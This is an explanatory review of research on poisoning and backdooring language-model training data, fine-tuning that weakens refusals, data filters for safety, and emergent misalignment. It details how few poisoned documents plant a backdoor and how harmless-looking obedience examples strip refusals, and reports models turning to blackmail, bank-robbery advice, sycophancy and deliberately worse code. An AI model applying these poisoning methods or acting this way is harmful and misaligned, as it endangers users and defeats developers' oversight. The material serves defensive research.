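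Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change the model's behaviour. Many attacks create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because they don't include the phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a poisoning attack needed about the same number of documents whatever the size of the training dataset. Researchers used to express the size of such an attack as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents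 but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many documents an attacker would need if, as an earlier study assumed, success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data. Olmo 3's pretraining data is included for scale, but nobody tested the attack on it.

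| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

One person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, but not 3.5 million.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests after the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

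These experiments don't show that a few hundred web pages could compromise a finished chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the fine-tuning and preference training that chat models go through.

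### Planted votes and instructions

Some companies train chatbots on users' conversations and votes, so users can influence the training data without being able to edit it directly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. Training on that user's votes made a 7-billion-parameter model repeat false claims about an invented animal, spread fake financial news and write insecure code. Hundreds of interactions were enough, and the model's general ability hardly changed.

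When the attacker could instead write training examples directly, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Ordinary users don't have such access, so this figure is an upper bound. The training set also had only 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. A popular chatbot collects far more votes, but Hillel and colleagues cite results from Souly and colleagues to argue that the extra votes might not dilute the attack.

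Checking a reward model's accuracy may not reveal that its preference data was poisoned. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained on poisoned preference data strongly favoured the attacker's text, but their ordinary evaluation scores gave little sign of it. Limiting how many votes from one account enter the training data would at least force an attacker to use more accounts.

Filters catch the crudest poisoned instructions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies could stop standard attacks, which often contain strange strings or openly biased text. Subtler examples are much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to help an attacker extract proprietary training data, into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Three anomaly detectors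 searched the requests, the answers and both together. Most searches found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378.

Draganov and colleagues also built an attack that none of their 11 data filters reliably stopped. It used short answers that never mentioned a particular person, country or religion to give models a hidden bias toward it. The attack still worked when a judge with an exact description of it screened the data, and even when a model rewrote every answer. Unlike the backdoors above, it depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. It is therefore poorly suited to attacking a huge public log, but it is a real concern for a developer who takes a whole dataset from one supplier.

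In addition to filtering data, Draganov and colleagues recommend recording where it came from and auditing the finished model. Their audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when it was hidden behind a trigger.

There is less evidence from deployed systems. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages, although it was often repeating what they told it to say. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that training on user votes had probably contributed. The incident suggests that votes can change a major product in ways its developer doesn't want, even without an attacker.

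### The people who read harmful text

People have to read disturbing text to label the training data for safety classifiers. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm to help OpenAI build a toxicity filter. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. All four workers *Time* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama said it offered counselling.

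The main court cases concern social media moderators, who do similar work but also see images and videos. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. Those diagnosed had joined the lawsuit and volunteered for assessment, so the figure doesn't measure how common the disorder is among moderators, and it is even less useful for estimating the rate among people who label only text.

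Model judges reduce how much harmful text people have to read. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used an existing classifier to grade every answer in its safety tests, with no further human review. But the classifier came from the BeaverTails project, whose crowdworkers had already read and labelled the examples. Using the classifier lets developers reuse those labels instead of exposing new workers to harmful text each time.

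People still label samples to check the judges. If a judge passes on only the severe or ambiguous cases, reviewers read less text, but a larger share of it is disturbing, so saving hours doesn't necessarily make the work less harmful. Employers can also limit time on severe material, let workers decline topics and pay for independent counselling.

### Material that is illegal to keep

Some material is illegal to possess even for someone who plans to filter it out. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of captioned images. Developers had already used the dataset to train image generators. LAION, the organisation behind it, withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed.

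Child-protection organisations share hashes of known illegal images. Developers can check their data against these hashes without anyone looking at the images, but the method misses new material.

The law on text varies more between countries than the law on images like those in LAION-5B. Canada's ban on child sexual abuse material covers some written works. In the United Kingdom, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime, although academic research may count as a reasonable excuse. A developer who wants to use real extremist manuals as negative examples therefore needs legal advice before downloading them. Personal data in conversation logs raises separate questions of privacy law.

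### Safety tests that leak into training

Publishing a test also makes it easier for its questions to end up in training data. Suppose 40% of a test's harmful requests also appear in training, paired with refusals. A model that refuses all of those but only 70% of the new ones would score 82%, which overstates how often it refuses unfamiliar requests. Decontamination can remove such copies, but not all paraphrases.

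Researchers have found this kind of overlap in published work on harmful fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that a widely reused version of BeaverTails had overlapping examples in the sets used for training the defence, attacking it and testing the result. *Representation Noising* drew on the same 18,106 examples for its defence and its attack. A defence may look strong in such tests because it has learned from the examples used against it. Huang and colleagues warn that this makes the evaluation meaningless.

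*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* instead used separate sets of 4,972 examples for the defence and 4,986 for the attack, then tested the model on 699 other questions. This removed the direct overlap, but all three sets and the classifier that graded the answers came from the BeaverTails project. A defence could still do well because it suits that project's style of question and definition of harm. Tests from an unrelated source would give stronger evidence, especially if their creators kept some questions private.

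## Why can harmless-looking data weaken safety, and can a filter find it?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. They suggest that a model may forget part of its safety training as its parameters change, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. A school that fine-tuned a safe model as a homework tutor could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

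He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested whether a few examples could cause most of the damage. They first used keywords to remove malicious requests and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. Then they chose 100 of the remaining examples, either at random or for their resemblance to harmful answers, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on them. These are the attack success rates on 520 harmful requests, in percent:

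| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples chosen by internal representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Full dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The rate was zero before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, so the harmless examples chosen from Alpaca did about as much damage. Many of these harmless examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. The full datasets did less damage than the worst 100 examples, but the comparison is inexact because the model trained on the full data once and on each small set five times.

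### How one example affects another

The gradient of an example's loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. If *θ* stands for the parameters, *η* for the learning rate and *∇ℓ(z)* for the gradient on a training example *z*, one step gives

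*θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z)*

For a small step, the loss on a harmful answer *h* changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

*ℓ(h; θ′) − ℓ(h; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(h) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(h)*

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position in two lists and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, training on *z* lowers the loss on the harmful answer, which makes that answer more likely.

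Suppose a model had only two parameters and the gradient for a harmful answer was (2, −1). If a harmless list of picnic ideas had the gradient (1, −1), the inner product of the two would be 3. At a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the picnic list would lower the harmful answer's loss by about 0.03, making the answer about 3% more likely. A step on an example with the gradient (−1, 1) would make it about 3% less likely. The score depends on the gradients and not on shared wording, so a picnic list can score highly without mentioning anything harmful.

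The method adapts LESS, a 2024 technique that selects instruction data whose gradients resemble those of a few examples of a skill the developer wants to improve. He and colleagues simplified it by measuring gradients only at the start of training, and used harmful answers in place of the skill examples. They also rescaled the gradients to equal magnitude, because the raw scores favoured short examples.

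Similarity to harmful answers turned out to be a poor score by itself. On Alpaca, the 100 highest-scoring examples led to an attack success rate of 46.6%, but the 100 lowest-scoring ones led to 53.1%. He and colleagues therefore subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests:

*score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe*

Here *g(z)* is the example's rescaled gradient, and the other two terms are averages over ten harmful answers and over the matching refusals. The highest-scoring examples now gave 66.5% and the lowest-scoring ones 3.8%. The subtraction probably helps by cancelling the topic and ordinary English that a harmful answer and a refusal share. The ranking worked less well on Dolly, where even the lowest-scoring examples gave 17.5%.

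### Similar to harm, or similar to each other?

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes a different explanation. If the training examples are all similar, the model may overfit to that narrow kind of text and lose its safety training, whether or not the examples resemble harmful answers.

To test this, the researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 random examples from a cluster of list-style requests. The resulting model had a harmfulness score of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for a model trained on the 100 examples most similar to harmful answers. On Dolly, the scores were 68.7% and 52.3%.

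The Alpaca result doesn't show whether similarity alone weakens safety, because the cluster consisted of lists, a format already known to be risky. A cluster of translation exercises, for example, would have been a better test. If similarity alone does weaken safety, a filter that scores examples one at a time will miss part of the problem, because the risk also depends on what else is in the dataset.

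The original safety training may matter too. The same researchers trained their own chat models on different selections of safety data. Models lost more safety when their safety examples resembled the later fine-tuning data, with harmfulness up to 10.3 percentage points higher than when the examples were dissimilar. The researchers recommend keeping safety data confidential, since an attacker who could read it could choose fine-tuning examples to match.

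### Filters based on internal representations

Gradients are noisy and take a lot of computation. Several newer filters instead use the model's activations as text passes through its layers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, describe a method called LARF, which begins by finding the layer that most affects refusals. They strengthen and weaken each layer's parameters by 10% or 20%, then count how many harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the largest effect. They average that layer's activations over a set of harmful answers and over refusals of the same requests, and score each training example by

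*score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)*

where *r* is the activation at the end of the example and *cos* is cosine similarity. An example scores highly if it is closer to the harmful answers than to the refusals.

Li and colleagues tried the filter on code, medical and mathematics data, removing the highest-scoring 2,000 of 10,000 examples from each. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, this lowered attack success rates by zero to six percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Task performance hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety.

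*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining whether a model fine-tuned on harmless data stops recognising harmful requests, or still recognises them but complies anyway. After fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate, but those for harmful requests shifted strongly towards compliance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm but has become more compliant. Their evidence shows that information about harm remains in the activations, but not that the model uses it when choosing an answer.

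DataShield measures how far each example would push the model towards compliance. It averages the activations for 100 harmful answers, subtracts the average for refusals of the same requests, and calls the result the compliance direction, *v*. The score for a training example is

*score = (h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v*

where *h* is the average activation over an answer. A positive score means that the dataset's answer lies further along the compliance direction than the model's own answer would. Generating an answer to every request would take too long, so the method approximates the model's answer from the activation at the end of the request.

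An ordinary safety classifier can find some of the risky examples, but in one test its lowest scores did not identify which examples were safe to train on. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard 3 rated most unsafe, and attack success reached 82.5%, not far below the 91.0% for DataShield's top 1,000. Some of these examples aren't entirely innocent, such as one of DataShield's top examples, which explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. But fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated safest still gave an attack success rate of 66.8%, compared with 2.0% for DataShield's lowest 1,000.

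In a more realistic test, they took 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the 20% that each method rated riskiest. The table gives attack success rates on direct harmful requests, in percent. The gradient method comes from He and colleagues.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Gradient method | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
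| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Filtering with LARF or DataShield helped in every case, but most of the models remained far less safe than before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a version with 20% of the data removed at random. It also probably contains a copying error, because on all three safety tests the gradient method's results for Llama 3 on Dolly are identical to the unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly. The small differences between LARF and DataShield are weak evidence that either is better.

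Researchers don't fully agree on what risky examples look like. Li and colleagues found that the Alpaca examples LARF ranked as riskiest had answers averaging about 350 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset, and that more than half were written point by point. They suggest that long, detailed answers disrupt a model's tendency to refuse briefly. In Dolly, DataShield gave its highest risk scores to brainstorming and open questions, and its lowest to tasks such as classification or extracting facts from a passage. Long answers, lists, brainstorming and open questions are all common in good instruction data, so a developer can't simply delete them all.

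### Screening data that customers upload

Companies that fine-tune models for customers face deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request by fine-tuning it on only ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. A moderation filter might catch such examples, so they also wrote ten that contained no toxic text but taught the model to put obeying the user first. Training on these had much the same effect.

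Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed a filter for this situation. The company first fine-tunes the model on everything the customer uploaded and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the company can release it without filtering. If it fails, GradShield scores each uploaded example by its effect on how the model begins its reply to a harmful request:

*S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")*

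A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Refusals often begin with "I" and harmful answers with "Sure", so a high *S* suggests that the model will refuse. In simplified form, an uploaded example *x* gets the score

*score(x) = ∇ℓ(x) · ∇S*

Training moves the parameters against the loss gradient, so a positive score means that training on *x* lowers *S* and makes compliance more likely. GradShield needs only one harmful request for this calculation, and scoring the whole upload takes about as long as one extra pass of training.

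The method sets a threshold for each upload from the distribution of its scores, because no fixed threshold suits every customer's data. It fits the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, the upload probably contains a separate harmful group, and the method places the threshold between the two groups. The company removes the examples above the threshold, trains the model again and repeats the test. It lowers the threshold if the model is still unsafe, and raises it if the model is safe but no longer does its task well. After a set number of failed attempts, the company rejects the upload.

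Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by mixing 1,000 conversation-summarising examples with 100 bad examples of different kinds. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Bad examples | No filter | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with harmful answers | 98 | 75 | 7 | 1 |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | 16 | 21 | 11 | 6 |
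| Harmless-looking lessons in obedience | 75 | 29 | 53 | 1 |

Llama Guard did almost as well as GradShield on the openly harmful answers but missed many of the examples that teach a model to obey. When harmful answers made up half of a dataset, attack success was 26% after filtering with GradShield's first threshold and 1% after a second round. When they made up 90%, attack success was still 25% after two rounds.

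These experiments all used deliberately contaminated data, in which the bad examples tended to form a distinct group. They don't show that GradShield would work as well on a dataset like Dolly, where the damage comes from ordinary examples. The method also depends on a reliable safety test. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors and harmful examples written in cipher, which can get past such a test.

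### Filtering almost a million examples

Most of these experiments used no more than a few tens of thousands of examples, partly because a full gradient is as large as the model. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues published SimpleLoRIF, a method that compresses the gradients enough to filter all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3.

The method computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. For each layer it uses, it randomly projects the gradient onto a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, then approximates the grid as the product of one column and one row. This leaves 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

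Reddy and colleagues then compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF and removed the 20% with the most similar gradients to create SafeTulu. For comparison, they made three other versions by removing 20% at random, the 20% that a model judge with a safety rubric rated worst, or the 20% that the earlier gradient method ranked highest. They fine-tuned models on each version and attacked them with GCG, which automatically searches for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The figures are attack success rates, in percent.

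| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Model judge | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the best result for every model, even though the gradients came from a different, smaller model. The judge barely helped the three small models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, random removal produced almost half of SafeTulu's improvement, so the choice of examples mattered less there. The models also became more resistant to a second attack, which approaches a harmful topic through several innocent-looking questions, but only by three to seven percentage points. Over-refusal and most capability scores changed little.

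Removing more data was not always better. On Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, but at 40% it rose to 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filtering. The judge's filter worked best when it removed 10% of the data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually runs out of harmful examples and starts removing ones that support safety.

Some of those may already be missing from SafeTulu. The filter removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and from WildGuardMix, another safety collection in Tulu 3, including some short refusals. The models still became safer, and the experiments don't explain why. Developers who use this kind of filter should check which refusals it removes, and could exempt the safety data to see whether the results improve.

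Among the mathematics collections, the judge removed almost the same share of each, about 15.5%, while the gradient filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4%. It was more likely to remove:

- solutions in which the model's Python code had failed with an error message
- simple requests to write a Python function
- arithmetic told as a story, without explicit algebra

Reddy and colleagues suspect that quick, direct answers reinforce a general habit of complying. LARF and DataShield instead found a pattern of long answers. In SafeTulu, the removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the 11 main collections and longer in two. All of these patterns are correlations. Testing whether failed code weakens safety, for example, would require removing only those examples and retraining the model.

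### A harder test with insecure code

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could link insecure code to emergent misalignment, the much broader misbehaviour that training on such code can cause. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 similar secure ones with those of harmful answers that the misaligned models had given to questions unrelated to code. They measured the results using AUC, the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

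The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, both already fine-tuned on the insecure code. Before that fine-tuning, the same models gave only 0.552 and 0.431. The method may therefore help developers trace misbehaviour after it appears, but in this test it could not have warned them beforehand. It also transferred poorly in one direction. The AUC dropped to 0.247 when the fine-tuned Qwen model processed harmful answers written by the Mistral model, so the secure examples usually scored higher than the insecure ones.

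SafeTulu's results come from one fine-tuning dataset and one set of unsafe answers, and three of the four models had fewer than two billion parameters. Reddy and colleagues measured only general safety, not specific problems such as sycophancy.

### Predicting the damage before training

Another approach is to judge the dataset as a whole. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a specific failure, such as deception or sycophancy. They found the true answers by giving the models multiple-choice tests before and after fine-tuning. They scored the forecasts by AUROC (another name for AUC) on stronger models and datasets that the forecaster had not been trained on.

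Frontier models did badly when asked for a forecast directly, with scores from 0.48 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues' own system reached 0.80 by combining four signals in a simple statistical model:

- how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure
- how strongly it pushes towards any failure
- how often the target model already shows the failure

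The first signal alone scored 0.71, better than any frontier model did when asked directly. But it gives every dataset the same score for a given failure, so a developer can't use it to choose between datasets. That choice requires the two signals that come from a language model reading the data.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a model remove individual examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations, all of which had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The model removed 244. On the multiple-choice tests, misalignment rose less with this filtering than without it in all four models they compared, but the effects were small and didn't always depend on which examples were removed. For Qwen3.5-4B, misaligned choices rose by 2.1 percentage points without filtering, 0.9 with it, and 4.1 after removing 244 examples at random. For GPT-4.1, the increases were 1.3, 1.2 and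 0.7, so random removal worked best.

The benefit of filtering was even less clear in open conversation. Another model held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions is small enough to be chance.

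UltraChat may have contained too little harmful material for the filter to make a difference. When Chen and colleagues made sycophantic business advice a tenth of the data, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice tests by 26% for one model and 59% for another. Subtler flaws were still hard to find. In a separate test, a classifier looked for coding answers that were deliberately worse than the model could have written, and found only 2% of them without the forecasts and 21% with them.

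## Does removing the offending examples remove the behaviour?

Several experiments from 2026 retrained models with and without the harmful examples suspected of causing bad behaviour. Removing the examples barely changed the behaviour in most experiments, but eliminated it in some.

### Emergent misalignment

Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly flawed examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

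Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards anything that makes bad advice more likely, and becoming more like a villain makes it more likely on every subject. To test this, they used a tool that breaks a model's activations into recognisable patterns. One pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

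Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model a fixed list of open-ended questions and calculating the share of its answers that a model judge marks as misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so rates from studies with different lists aren't comparable.

A model that scores zero for misalignment may still be affected by the bad examples left in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice but only at 75% for code. The villain pattern was already stronger at 5%, when the model's answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment.

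### A case where deletion works

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tested several data attribution methods, which estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. They used a dataset where they knew which examples were bad, made by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

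| Method | Bad examples removed | Bad share of what remained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 50% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each example against a description of the behaviour. The judge missed 163 bad examples, but these were too few among 5,837 ordinary chats to cause any misalignment that the test could detect. The judge's task was easy because reckless financial advice looks very different from ordinary chat.

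The gradient method removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Chance differences between training runs may explain this, but some bad examples also do more damage than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They estimated how much each example *z* contributes to a behaviour *φ* with an influence function:

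*influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)*

Here *∇ℓ(z)* is the gradient of the loss on the example, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole dataset. The formula resembles the one for a single training step, with *H⁻¹* in place of the learning rate. *H⁻¹* shrinks parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on other examples. *H* is too large to compute exactly, but EK-FAC can approximate it.

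A model trained only on bad career advice had a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing 20% at random made almost no difference. Removing the *least* influential 20% raised the rate to almost 55%.

Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, caused roughly as much misalignment as training on the full set. A filter that removes most of the bad examples may therefore do little to prevent it, unless good examples greatly outnumber the bad ones that remain.

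### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee then tried the same methods on behaviours that Olmo 3 seemed to pick up during ordinary fine-tuning:

- using bold type
- presenting both sides of an argument
- citing ethical theories
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

Researchers trained a cut-down version of the model on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original data. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing the same number at random, with refusal the only clear exception.

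Removing the top 10% of examples also didn't make the model use a rare phrase like "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like it. In another test, Rosser and Lee stripped all the bold formatting from the training data, and the model used bold in as many answers as before.

### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to refuse but only elicited most of the other behaviours. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 goes through mid-training, which includes many examples of instructions and reasoning. The model may have learned there how an assistant typically writes, including the bold type and the balanced arguments. If so, almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers would bring out the whole set of habits, and deleting the examples that display one habit would not remove it.

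When the model was fine-tuned on coding problems alone, refusal did not increase. The other six behaviours still appeared, although bold type and comments that feelings are valid were less common. Adding back the examples that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal made the model refuse again.

Rosser and Lee also took answers from the finished Olmo 3 model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, it continued as the finished model had. The exceptions were refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid, which suggests that fine-tuning taught both. But filtering removed only one of them, so this test doesn't fully predict when filtering will work. They can't rule out another explanation, that fine-tuning does teach these behaviours but through weak signals in nearly every example.

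The cut-down model is also a poor stand-in for the real one. It gave usable answers as an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. One apparent success, in which the probe reduced references to ethical theories, came from a model that had barely learned to act as an assistant.

The exception is an awkward one for safety. Refusal, which developers usually want to keep, was the easiest behaviour to remove by deleting data.

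### Replacing answers in Gemini's training data

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares deleting examples with replacing their answers. It covers three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

They fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 requests from Olmo 3's training data, varying only which model wrote the answers. The trained model showed the date doubts and the blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the ones originally used for Olmo 3. The distress depended more on the requests than on which model answered them.

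Next, the researchers looked for small groups of requests that mattered most. They chose the 734 requests where an answer mentioned a date for date doubts, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play for blackmail. Replacing Gemini's answers to these requests with the Olmo ones removed the trait, even though Gemini's other answers stayed in the data. Deleting the same requests had almost no effect.

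The researchers had listed several possible reasons why filtering fails. Their results count against some of them:

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Unlikely for date doubts and blackmail, because the Olmo answers removed both |
| The requests themselves cause the trait | Unlikely for the same two traits, because the requests stayed the same, but possible for distress |
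| The answers carry hidden patterns that work only between models with the same starting parameters | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters |
| The model infers a complete "Gemini" character from the answers | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits responded differently |
| Mild examples that the filter missed lead to stronger forms of the trait | Still possible |

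A looser version of the character explanation also remains possible. If Gemini's other answers fit a character who would doubt the date, a model trained without the date-related requests generalises from those other answers. Replacing the answers to those requests instead trains it directly on a different response. Either remaining explanation would account for the gap between deletion and replacement, and the experiments don't show which is correct. Google DeepMind describes the results as preliminary.

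### Correcting bad advice instead of deleting it

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares deleting bad examples with correcting them. The starting dataset had 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary chats. Epifano either deleted a random selection of the bad examples or had another model write correct answers to the same questions.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained three times on each version of the data. Models trained on the untouched data gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples lowered that rate to 26.8%, a change small enough to be chance, while correcting the same examples lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad examples lowered the rate to 26.3%, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1%.

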